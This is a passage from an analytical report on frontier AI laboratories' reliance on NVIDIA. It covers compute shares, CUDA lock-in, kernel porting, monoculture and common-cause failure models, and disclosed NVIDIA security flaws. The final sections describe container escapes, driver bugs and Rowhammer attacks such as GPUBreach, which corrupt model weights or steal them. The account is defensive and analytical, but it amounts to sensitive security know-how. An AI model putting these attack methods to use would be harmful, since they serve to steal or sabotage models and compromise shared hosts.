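| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| All five (from unrounded figures) | 6.13 | 3.18 (52%) | 4.39 (72%) |

The capacity estimates are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for DeepMind runs from 1.01 to 2.55 million, and changing only DeepMind's figure would turn the 55% into 60% at the low end or 47% at the high end. Epoch has since raised its median for SpaceXAI from 615,000 to 635,000, which makes almost no difference. Converting different chips into a common unit adds further error. Epoch cautions that the chips differ in memory and software stability, and that the unit is most accurate for training.

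A larger problem is that Epoch's figures combine training, research and inference. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its capacity to serve users and half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development capacity went to experiments, not to the final training of released models. The 50–70% result is therefore NVIDIA's share of all the computing these laboratories did. Its share of frontier training could be higher or lower, depending mainly on where Anthropic trains and how much training DeepMind does.

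Even so, the five laboratories as a group do not appear to depend on NVIDIA much more than other buyers do, since NVIDIA's share of all the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 is roughly 65%. Epoch AI estimates that the five used less than half of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025.

Capacity matters less for theft, because a thief needs access to only one machine that holds the model. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA's GPUs and on other chips, so at least four of the five laboratories have valuable models on machines that run NVIDIA's driver. A forced shutdown of NVIDIA's GPUs would affect the laboratories much less evenly. SpaceXAI would lose almost all its computing capacity, while Anthropic would keep its Trainium chips and TPUs.

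### The Hugging Face audit

Outside the largest laboratories, the evidence comes mainly from published models and papers. Ríos and colleagues, who work on policy at Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, studied the 4,000 most downloaded models as of early May 2026. Their program searched each model's description page and any linked research paper or code repository for signs of the training hardware. A strong sign, such as the word "cuda", could be enough to identify the hardware. If the program found only weaker signs, it passed the text to a language model to classify.

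NVIDIA appeared in 1,581 of the 3,876 models in the final count (41%). At least 40% of the models had no recoverable evidence of any chip. NVIDIA's share of the remaining models is at least 68%.

The audit is better evidence of how little developers disclose than of which chips they use. Its method probably counts some models for the wrong supplier. PyTorch uses "cuda" as the device name even on AMD GPUs, and many description pages contain the word only in their instructions for running the finished model. The audit may also count some models trained on NVIDIA's chips as TPU models, because it treats a feature of Google's JAX framework as a strong sign of TPUs, although JAX runs on both. It also gives a small model that one person trained in an afternoon the same weight as one that occupied a data centre for months.

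Ríos and colleagues write that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses which hardware trained which model, but OpenAI had disclosed this for GPT-5.5 five weeks earlier.

The preference for NVIDIA is stronger in research papers. Air Street Press projects that NVIDIA chips will account for about 91% of accelerator mentions in AI papers in 2026 (44,715 of 49,339). Mentions of TPUs fell by 7% in the same projection, even though Google was training its main models on them. Papers are therefore a poor guide to what the closed laboratories use, but they give a fair idea of what young researchers learn to use, which helps keep employers on CUDA.

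### What holds developers to CUDA

A training program written in PyTorch contains few direct references to NVIDIA. Its dependence on NVIDIA is mostly in the code underneath, especially in kernels, the small programs that a GPU executes for each operation. NVIDIA's libraries supply good kernels for common operations. Frontier laboratories also write their own, because keeping the arithmetic units busy for a few percent more of the time saves a great deal of money when 100,000 GPUs run a kernel for weeks. The laboratories fit these kernels to one chip's memory sizes and timing, which makes them fast but hard to move to another chip.

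Debugging tools matter just as much. A run on thousands of chips can slow down because of one faulty cable, or start producing nonsense because of one rounding error. Engineers who have spent years with NVIDIA's profilers and error checkers recognize these problems quickly. Other suppliers have similar tools, but engineers would have to learn them, along with a new set of typical faults.

Some models are designed for particular hardware. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, claims it can navigate your messy prompts* reports that OpenAI designed GPT-5.5 together with the GB200 and GB300 systems used to train and serve it. Designers can choose the sizes of a model's layers, or the number of bits in each weight, to suit a particular chip. The model will still run on another chip, but it may be much slower. Eassa, writing for NVIDIA in *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely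 on NVIDIA*, presents OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2 as then the latest example of leading developers using the company's whole stack.

### Porting one kernel

A small kernel is enough to show where the work lies. Many language models repeatedly rescale the row of numbers that represents each word or part of a word, so that the values stay within a convenient range. In a common version, called RMS normalization, a row x₁ … xₙ becomes

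yᵢ = gᵢxᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)/n + ε)

where the gᵢ are weights that the model learns and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The multiplications are easy to do in parallel. The sum is harder, because every thread, meaning each of the many workers that execute the kernel at once, needs the total before it can finish.

A CUDA kernel might use 256 threads to process a row of 4,096 numbers. Each thread squares 16 of the numbers and adds up the squares. NVIDIA's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and threads in a group can pass values directly to one another, so each of the eight groups quickly adds its 32 subtotals together. The groups write their totals to a small shared memory on the chip, the kernel adds the eight totals, and every thread then rescales its own 16 numbers.

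AMD's GPUs work in much the same way, and AMD provides a tool, HIPIFY, that replaces the names of CUDA functions with AMD's equivalents. Those replacements are most of the work of porting this kernel. But AMD's MI300 and MI355X run threads in groups of 64. If the programmer changes the group size in the line that selects which thread reports the subtotal, but not in the loop that passes values between threads, each group reports the sum of only its first 32 threads, and half the row is left out of the total. The program gives no error message, but its outputs are too large by a factor of about √2.

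Anyone who loads a finished model will notice this, because the answers will be bad. A team that trains a new model from scratch might not, since the learned weights gᵢ can shrink to make up for much of the error. Nobody would then notice the bug until someone ran the model with a correct kernel.

The CUDA code can't be reused on a TPU, because the programmer does not direct individual threads there. Instead, the programmer rewrites the same formula in JAX, and Google's compiler, XLA, divides the work and combines it with neighbouring operations to avoid memory reads and writes. An operation as simple as this one may need nothing more. If the compiler does badly, as it can with new forms of attention, the programmer has to write a kernel by hand in a separate language, Pallas, and plan how data moves between the TPU's main memory and its small on-chip memory.

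Amazon's compiler for Trainium can also start from the formula. A programmer who wants more control can use Amazon's kernel language, NKI, but has to lay out the data differently. The CUDA version used 256 threads to sum a single row. Trainium's on-chip memory has 128 parallel lanes, so the natural design puts one whole row in each lane and sums 128 rows at once.

Training also needs a second kernel, which computes how the error depends on each xᵢ and gᵢ. The engineers must take that kernel, and every other custom kernel in the program, through the same steps. They must also replace NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging results between GPUs, and reconsider how they split the model across chips, because suppliers connect them in different patterns.

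### Small differences in the results

Even a correct port does not give identical numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because the format cannot store −99,999,999 and rounds it to −100,000,000. The AMD, TPU and Trainium kernels each add the row in a different order. Engineers therefore have to accept results that agree within a tolerance, and a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding can also hide a small bug.

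The effects can build up over a long answer. Ríos and colleagues cite 2025 measurements by Yuan and colleagues in which a model's accuracy varied by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words), partly because of the hardware. They also cite an Epoch AI test in which Zhipu's GLM-4.6 scored from about 0% to 85% on the same science questions, depending on which company was serving it. The second result is weak evidence about chips, because rounding is very unlikely to lower a score from 85% to zero, while a badly configured service easily could. It does show that a deployment can go badly wrong and still return answers.

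### What the tools automate

Several tools now take over parts of this work.

| Tool | What it does for the developer | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Sends standard operations to the library for the installed chip | Custom kernels, and standard operations that the chip's supplier has tuned poorly |
| Triton, a kernel language that OpenAI released | Lets one kernel run on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, by arranging the threads automatically | Choosing block sizes and other settings for each chip |
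| JAX with XLA | Builds kernels from formulas and adds the exchanges between chips | Rewriting PyTorch programs, and hand-written kernels where the compiler does badly |
| Translation layers, such as HIPIFY and ZLUDA | Convert CUDA code for other GPUs, or run compiled CUDA programs on them | Hidden assumptions about the chip, NVIDIA-only features, and all chips that aren't GPUs |
| AI coding agents | Write a kernel, test it against the original, time it and try again | Faults that the tests miss, and long trials on thousands of chips |

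AI agents probably make the biggest difference, because writing kernels suits them well. An agent can check a new kernel's output against the old one's, time how fast it runs, and make hundreds of attempts overnight. It could catch the missing half of the row in minutes if someone gave it a test with a tight enough tolerance. Discovering that a training run becomes unstable in its third week is much harder to automate, because each attempt occupies a data centre for three weeks.

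Chip companies are already using agents in this way. Constantin (2026) reports in *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* that AMD will use Claude to speed up development of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA. OpenAI used its own models for parts of the design of the Jalapeño chip, which went from first design to the start of manufacturing in nine months. That figure measures chip design, not software porting. But samples were running GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark by June 2026, so OpenAI had moved at least one model to a chip without CUDA.

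Anthropic's experience suggests that the whole job used to take far longer. According to Forlini, its prospectus says that the software layer that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, NVIDIA and AMD chips took "years of significant investment to build". A company selling shares has reason to stress how hard its technology is to copy. Much of the investment also predates today's more capable agents, so a competitor starting in late 2026 would probably need less time.

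The largest laboratories have the most to gain from porting their software from CUDA to other chips. Epoch cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that an hour on Google's TPU v7 costs 44% less than an hour on NVIDIA's GB200, which has a similar peak speed. That figure roughly reflects Google's own cost, and outside customers save less. But OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, so saving even 1% would free $500 million, enough to pay a large team of kernel engineers. A university group with eight GPUs would spend more on porting than it could save, which helps explain why published research still relies so heavily on NVIDIA hardware while the largest laboratories sign contracts with multiple chip suppliers.

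A laboratory reduces its exposure to flaws in NVIDIA's products only when it moves work to other chips. Portable software alone is not enough, because even a Triton kernel needs NVIDIA's driver to run on an NVIDIA GPU. The laboratory must also have the other chips installed before anything goes wrong, with tested software and enough spare capacity to take the work.

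## When identical systems fail together

A laboratory that replaces some of its NVIDIA chips with another supplier's is much less likely to lose everything at once, but more likely to lose something, because attackers now have two sets of flaws to try. Variety therefore reduces the risk of harms that require every site to fail, but can increase it when one failure is enough, as when a thief needs only one copy of a model. Security researchers debated most of this twenty years ago in relation to Microsoft Windows.

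### The quarrel over Windows

In September 2003, when Windows ran on the great majority of personal computers, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, could use one Windows flaw to reach most of the world's computers. The paper also blamed Microsoft for tying its applications to its operating system, which kept customers from leaving and made the software more complex. Among other remedies, it proposed keeping any single operating system on fewer than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

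Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* pointed out that the trade group that published the report included Sun and Oracle, two of Microsoft's competitors. Daniel Geer called the study a personal initiative of its seven authors, and his employer, the security company @stake, fired him. Neither the group's membership nor the firing affects whether the report's argument is right.

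Freedom to Tinker (2004) called the extra risk of using a popular product the "monoculture penalty" and gave two reasons for it. Attackers prefer common products because each exploit works on more machines, and infections spread faster when most of the machines a worm tries are vulnerable. If each infected machine tries r others before someone cleans it, and a fraction f of machines run the product, it infects about rf new ones, so the worm keeps spreading only if rf is above 1. For r = 2, a product with 90% of the market gives 1.8 and the worm spreads, while a product with 40% gives 0.8 and it dies out. Attackers' preference for common products applies fully to AI laboratories, but faster spread probably matters little between them because one company's GPU servers seldom accept connections from another's.

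The critics doubted that diversity was a practical answer to the danger, which few of them denied. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) objected that a company with two operating systems has to watch for the flaws of both. eWeek's *Theres More than One Monoculture* cited the 1988 Morris worm, which exploited several different flaws, and concluded that the victims' real common weakness was carelessness. A more complicated mix of systems would probably make carelessness worse. Bradner (2004) accepted that an organization with ten unrelated operating systems would expose only about a tenth of its machines to any one flaw, but could not see where more than three would come from, and called the talk of monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". A buyer of AI accelerators has a similar problem today.

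Bruce Schneier, one of the seven authors, had moved much closer to the critics' view by 2010. In *Software Monoculture*, published on Schneier on Security, he wrote that one system locked down by experts is far safer than two run by people who know each less well. He added that using two systems is little better than using one, and that a mixed network is vulnerable to attacks on any of its parts. Geer still took the danger seriously, but he acknowledged in ACM Queue that there are advantages both to making all computers alike and to making them all different.

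### Losing one site and losing all five

A small calculation shows what those advantages are. Suppose five sites each face a 2% chance of compromise in a year. In one world they share a stack, and an exploit that works on one site takes all five. In the other, each site has its own stack and the risks are independent. For n independent sites that each have risk p,

P(all lost) = pⁿ

P(at least one lost) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

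With p = 0.02 and n = 5, the two worlds compare as follows.

| Result after one year | One shared stack | Five independent stacks |
|---|---|---|
| At least one site lost | 2% | 9.6% |
| At least three sites lost | 2% | 0.008% |
| All five sites lost | 2% | about 3 in a billion |
| Expected number of sites lost | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Variety spreads losses over more years without changing their expected number. Bad years come more often, but terrible years almost never happen.

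Whether that is a good trade depends on how the damage grows with the number of sites lost. If each loss does the same damage, the expected damage is the same for the shared stack and the independent ones. The shared stack is worse if losing all five sites does much more than five times the damage of losing one, because no site is left to take over the work. If damage grows with the square of the number lost, the expected damage is 0.5 for the shared stack and 0.108 for the independent ones. If the first loss does all the damage, the figures are 0.02 and 0.096, so variety makes the expected damage almost five times as high.

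If a company keeps copies of the same model at five sites, a thief who has stolen one copy gains nothing by stealing another. A thief may want models from more than one of five rival laboratories, since those models differ, but someone who only wants a model near the frontier can stop after the first. By contrast, a service that can run from any of five sites suffers an outage only when all five are down, so its operator has good reason to want the sites to fail separately.

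The calculation assumes the same 2% risk for shared and independent stacks, but the older arguments suggest that sharing could change the risk. If popularity attracts attackers and doubles the shared stack's risk to 4%, its expected losses double too, but its chance of at least one loss is still less than half the 9.6% for independent stacks. If expert attention halves the risk to 1%, the chance of losing all five is still about three million times higher than with independent stacks. Moderate errors in the 2% therefore don't change which arrangement is better at avoiding any loss at all, or which is better at avoiding the loss of all five.

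Using five stacks might not raise the chance of at least one loss if attackers' effort is limited. Attackers who have time to study only one stack's worth of code a year would have to divide their attention among the five. If that cut each stack's risk to 0.4%, the chance of at least one loss would be about 2%, the same as with the shared stack. Such a limit seems more plausible for a small criminal group than for a state, and less plausible for anyone now that AI agents do much of the searching.

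The value of a second variety, which Schneier considered small, depends on how many sites an operator needs to keep running. With three sites on one stack and two on another, the chance of losing all five falls from 2% to 0.04%, so an operator who needs only one working site is much better off. But the chance of losing at least two sites rises to almost 4%, which leaves an operator who needs four worse off.

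### Risks that different products share

Real AI stacks are rarely identical or independent. Two laboratories with different chips may still run the same version of Linux, hire the same contractor or rent space in the same building. If something they share causes both to fail, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, models such failures by grouping components likely to fail from the same cause, usually because they are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Using chips from different manufacturers removes only one of those similarities.

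The simplest model splits each site's risk p into a shared fraction β and an independent remainder. A shared event with probability βp takes every site. In years without one, each site fails separately with probability

q = (1 − β)p / (1 − βp)

The denominator keeps each site's total risk at exactly p. The chances for n sites are then

P(all lost) = βp + (1 − βp)qⁿ

P(at least one lost) = 1 − (1 − βp)(1 − q)ⁿ

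Setting β to 0 gives the independent stacks again, and setting it to 1 gives the shared stack. The expected number of losses is 0.1 in every row below.

| Shared fraction β | All five lost | At least one lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3 in a billion | 9.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The difference between the first two rows matters most. If only a tenth of each site's risk is shared, the chance of losing every site is 2 in 1,000, more than 600,000 times the figure for full independence. The chance of losing at least one site stays close to 9.6%. To reduce the risk of total loss to one in a million, β would have to be about 0.00005, which is too small for anyone to measure for a software stack.

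The "3 in a billion" figure is therefore not a useful estimate of the risk. With any realistic shared fraction β, the risk of total loss is roughly βp. Halving β halves that risk, which is a worthwhile but ordinary gain.

One crude assumption in the model is that a shared event disables either every site or none. Reliability engineers have versions with separate probabilities for losing two, three or four components together, but these need additional data that does not exist for AI data centres.

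### Independently written programs

An approach called N-version programming relied on something like the hope that separately written software would have a β close to zero. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If failures are independent, three mediocre programs can make one very good system. Airbus had already put pairs of separately written programs in charge of the slats and flaps of its A310.

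Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reported the first large test of the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in California each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program read simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

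Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

To find out whether chance could explain this, Knight and Leveson took each program's observed failure rate pᵢ and calculated how often two or more would fail on the same input if the failures were independent:

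P(two or more) = 1 − P(none) − P(exactly one)

If programs fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input, P(none), is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the failure rate of program i. The programs' published failure rates then imply that two or more would fail together on about 127 inputs in a million, a tenth of the number observed. The observed number was 100.51 standard deviations above the expected one, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one California program 936 times. They failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected by chance.

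About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Several students, for example, tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, forgetting that it can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working independently make mistakes on the same parts.

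This explanation has a neat mathematical form. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. Even if two programmers work with no contact at all, the chance that both versions fail on a random input is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all programmers' versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A version then fails 0.5% of the time on average, and two versions fail together 0.25% of the time, which is a hundred times the rate for independent failures.

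One objection is that this reflects a badly chosen baseline rather than real dependence. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a similar point about machine-learning models that agree strikingly often. In one dataset, the apparent monoculture almost vanished once they accounted for the difficulty of each item. The distinction matters for explaining why systems agree, but an operator loses both systems either way. Knight and Leveson had made this point earlier, writing that the cause of a joint failure makes no difference in use.

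### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment for years. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked without proper development discipline, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the shared faults, and cited their own experiment at UCLA, in which identical faults were rare.

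Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA group had counted identical faults and had not published a test of whether failures coincided. Different mistakes in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's students had. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in that study.

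Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in this exchange, since the NASA result directly answered the main objection. But they had shown something narrower than both admirers and critics sometimes assumed.

By the figures in their reply, voting did lower the average failure rate, from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 0.000001. The researchers had tested only one small problem, with programs of at most about a thousand lines, and they warned against applying the result to other software without further experiments.

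Two studies from 2026 examine the same question with AI systems as the programmers. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents from several companies. Of 69 attempts in Python, Rust and Pascal, 48 passed the acceptance test. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two of these 48 programs failed together, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many contained the same geometrical mistake, which appeared in all three languages.

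Majority votes among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for the method. But much of that gain comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single-version average would have been about 173.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, with twelve models and 224 problems, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among three versions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 27% when all three came from the same model. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request made much less difference than changing the model. If chip companies come to rely on the same few models to write their drivers and libraries, their products may therefore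 share more mistakes than their separate brands suggest.

These experiments show that separately written programs do not necessarily fail independently, but they don't give a value of β for AI hardware. Their inputs were random or came from prepared test suites, whereas an attacker looks for the worst input. Also, two programs that give wrong answers on the same input are not necessarily vulnerable to the same exploit.

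### Attacks that uniformity prevents

So far, every attack has exploited a flaw in the product. In 2007, when the US Air Force planned to put nearly the same software on all its new desktop computers, it asked a group of experts about the danger. In the resulting workshop report, Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell sort attacks by who introduced the weakness (Schneider 2008, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*).

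| Kind of attack | Source of the weakness | Effect of uniform systems |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | The administrator or user who set up the machine | Helps, because experts can prepare one sound configuration for all |
| Technology attack | The company that wrote the software | Hurts, because every machine has the same flaw |
| Trust attack | The architect who let machines rely on one another | Helps, because a mixed network offers more ways in |

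To illustrate the last row with numbers, suppose the five independent stacks are in one network whose machines trust each other completely, so that whoever breaks into one controls the rest. The chance of losing all five is then the chance of losing at least one, 9.6%, compared with 2% for the shared stack, so variety makes even the worst outcome more likely. A laboratory that adds a second kind of chip but leaves both clusters open to the same administrator accounts is in roughly this position.

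Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, recommended artificial diversity as a defense against technology attacks. It needs no second supplier. The operating system can place a program's code and data at random addresses in memory each time it runs. An exploit that depends on exact addresses then usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. Windows Vista did this for the operating system, and their report advised the Air Force to move to it quickly from Windows XP. They concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity is "a very sensible defense".

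The method has limits, several of which their workshop report acknowledges. It works only with some probability, and it turns a break-in into a crash, which helps little if the service must keep running. It also doesn't protect against a program that runs as written but accepts a file it should reject, or against malicious code in the supplier's own release.

Their case for uniformity depends on the belief that most attacks at the time exploited bad configurations. The workshop's participants had no data to confirm this, and they expected attackers to turn to other methods once configurations improved. The balance between the benefits and risks of uniformity is just as uncertain for AI laboratories. Compared with an ordinary office, a company with skilled engineers and strong enemies probably has more to fear from flaws in the product and less from careless setup.

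### Same product, different exposure

In the calculation, the whole shared stack fails at once because one exploit is assumed to work everywhere. Real monocultures are less uniform. Schneier gave the example of the Storm worm, which infected between one and ten million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. The others ran different versions, sat behind different firewalls or had antivirus software that recognized the worm.

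Suppose that in 4% of years somebody uses a working exploit against the shared stack, and that each site has an even chance of being open to it, independently of the others. Each site's yearly risk is still 2%. The chance of losing all five, however, is

0.04 × 0.5⁵ = 0.00125

or about one in 800, compared with one in 50 when every site is exposed. The chance of losing at least one rises to 3.9%. If only one site in eight is open to any given exploit, and exploits appear in 16% of years, the results are about 5 in a million and 7.8%. Differences in version and setup thus do some of the work of different products, with the same drawback.

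Laboratories differ in their software versions, chips and settings, but these differences are seldom independent. They read the same security bulletins, buy the newest chips in the same months and copy the supplier's recommended settings. If they all update promptly, they are protected from old flaws but exposed to any new ones at the same time.

An attacker who breaks into one laboratory after another risks discovery at each step, and once a victim or the supplier understands the attack, the remaining targets can install a fix or disconnect. A thief who wants one model can accept that risk. A saboteur who wants to stop all five laboratories on the same day has to get into every network and stay hidden until then, even if a shared flaw removes the need to find five different exploits.

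A release from the supplier can remove much of that work because customers install it themselves, as happened by accident with the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024.

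## Flaws found in NVIDIA's software and memory

Security researchers have broken out of containers through NVIDIA's toolkit and taken control of host machines through its driver. In 2026, researchers took over a computer by disturbing the memory on an NVIDIA card while its error correction was on. In every case they first had to run their own code on the machine, so these flaws are most dangerous to customers who share hardware with strangers and much less dangerous to a laboratory that rents whole clusters.

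All these flaws are shared flaws, which an attacker has to exploit separately at each site. The people who found them reported demonstrations but no thefts or sabotage. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who quietly copied a model would leave little evidence.

### Two container escapes

Researchers from Wiz found two container escapes in two years in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which has administrator rights on the host.

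The earlier flaw is listed as CVE-2024-0132 in the public catalogue of software flaws. The toolkit checked a file and used it a moment later, and a crafted container image could change the file in between. This gave the attacker access to the host's files, and the attacker could then take control of the machine. NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024, but Trend Micro, a security company, reported that it was incomplete. Customers who had installed it were still vulnerable to a variant of the attack until NVIDIA fixed that too in February 2025. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-6424* (2025) gives the variant a severity of 8.3 out of 10 and lists every toolkit version up to 1.17.3 as vulnerable.

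The later flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity of 9.0 and was much simpler to exploit. The toolkit started a helper program on the host with administrator rights, and the helper inherited settings from the container image. An attacker could therefore build an image whose settings made the helper run the attacker's code. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* lists as affected all toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and versions up to 25.3.1 of NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a cluster.

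Wiz reported the flaw at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its fix 59 days later. The contest's organizer, Zero Day Initiative, dates the report to 5 June in its advisory, *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025). Counting from that date, the fix took 40 days. Both periods are well within the 90 days that researchers commonly allow a supplier before they publish a flaw.

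Zero Day Initiative classes CVE-2025-23266 as a local attack because the attacker must already be able to run code with low privileges on the target. It is often wrongly described as a remote attack that endangered every cloud provider. Wiz tells operators that the risk depends on whether a stranger's container will run on a host, not on whether the host is reachable from the internet. An attacker can get a container to run there by renting space on a service that accepts customers' images, tricking a developer into using a bad image, or tampering with the store from which a company loads its images. The danger was serious for a provider that ran many customers' containers on one host without a separate virtual machine for each.

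Wiz may have encouraged the misreading by calling the flaw a "systemic risk" and describing the toolkit as the backbone of GPU services at all the major cloud providers. The scoring system also adds to the confusion. Positive Technologies' record for the variant of the earlier flaw lists the attack vector as the network, presumably because a malicious image can arrive that way, but it also lists user action as a requirement for the attack to work.

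Press reports also said Wiz had estimated that CVE-2025-23266 affected 37% of cloud environments. Wiz's write-up of the flaw does not include the figure, and Wiz sells a product that finds vulnerable machines. If an "environment" is one customer's whole cloud account, as it usually is in such statistics, a single test machine is enough to put the account in the 37%. The estimate is better evidence of how many companies have the toolkit somewhere than of how many an outside attacker could have broken into.

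### The kernel driver

Fixing the toolkit still leaves the driver exposed, because a container that uses a GPU must be able to send the driver commands. Quarkslab, a French security company, found that ordinary users on Linux can directly call most of the driver's command interfaces, which NVIDIA intended for its own libraries. Quarkslab's researchers tested the memory-management commands by hand and found two flaws, which NVIDIA fixed in October 2025. They worked from source code that NVIDIA has published since 2022, which attackers can also read.

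In *CUDA de Grâce*, a talk at the Hexacon security conference, Palmiotti and Lovejoy (2025) of IBM's X-Force team showed how an attacker could use a driver flaw to escape from a container and attack other tenants. They targeted "serverless" services, in which customers submit jobs and the provider decides which machine runs them. Such a service may run two strangers' jobs on the same machine without either of them knowing.

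The public summary of the talk is short, but an AI-written review on the same page adds that the flaw was a double free, in which two simultaneous operations make the driver release the same piece of memory twice. An attacker can use this to overwrite data that the kernel trusts. The review also says the researchers ran the attack in a live Azure environment, but it doesn't say that they reached another customer's data there. NVIDIA credits Palmiotti and Lovejoy with three flaws, CVE-2025-23282, CVE-2025-23332 and CVE-2025-33219, which confirms that they found real flaws. It is much less clear how many cloud services the attack would have worked on.

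In May 2026 NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its Windows and Linux drivers, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, has a severity score of 8.8 and could give an attacker control of the machine. The UAE Cyber Security Council's advisory on the same fixes lists GeForce gaming cards and Tesla data-centre cards among the affected products.

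Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026051922* (2026) counts 15 flaws in that release and rates them all low, apparently because an attacker needs local access to exploit them. That rating suits office computers, where someone with local access has already got past the main defenses. The other rating suits cloud providers that rent out shared GPUs, because they sell local access to anyone with a credit card and should treat the same flaws as urgent.

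### Changing memory by reading it

Flaws in the driver or the toolkit can be fixed with a software update, but Rowhammer exploits the physics of memory chips. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every row regularly, once every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards. To read any data, the chip must open the whole row that contains it, which slightly disturbs the rows on either side. A program that opens one row thousands of times between two refreshes can drain a cell in the next row until its bit flips. Because the program only reads its own memory, the usual checks on who may write where don't stop it from changing someone else's.

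Researchers have studied the effect in ordinary computer memory since 2014. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) of the University of Toronto produced the first bit flips in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, and found eight flips in four of the memory's banks, which are separately operated blocks of rows. Each flip required opening a nearby row at least about 12,000 times.

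One flip can be enough to ruin an AI model. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, made up of a sign s, a five-bit exponent e and a ten-bit fraction f:

weight = (−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

Weights are usually small, and the first bit of the exponent is 0 for any value below 2. Flipping it to 1 adds 16 to e, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, far larger than the values it is added to. The Toronto researchers arranged for another user's image-recognition model to occupy a vulnerable spot in the memory while the two users took turns on the GPU. A single flip cut the model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, and all five models they tried fell below 1%. This sabotage is crude because anyone who uses the model will notice it at once.

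The next attack, described in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), was much more useful for stealing data. It flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine which parts of memory each program may use. By corrupting one entry, an ordinary program could rewrite its own page table and gain access to all of the GPU's memory. The researchers read out a language model's weights and another program's secret cryptographic keys. They also altered one instruction in NVIDIA's cuBLAS mathematics library while it was in GPU memory, which reduced the accuracy of models that used it from as much as 80% to zero.

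They then took control of the host computer. Many machines have an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the host's memory a device such as a GPU can reach. The IOMMU was on during the attack but did not stop it, because NVIDIA's kernel driver trusted some data that the GPU was allowed to write. An untrusted GPU program is therefore a risk even on a workstation with only one user.

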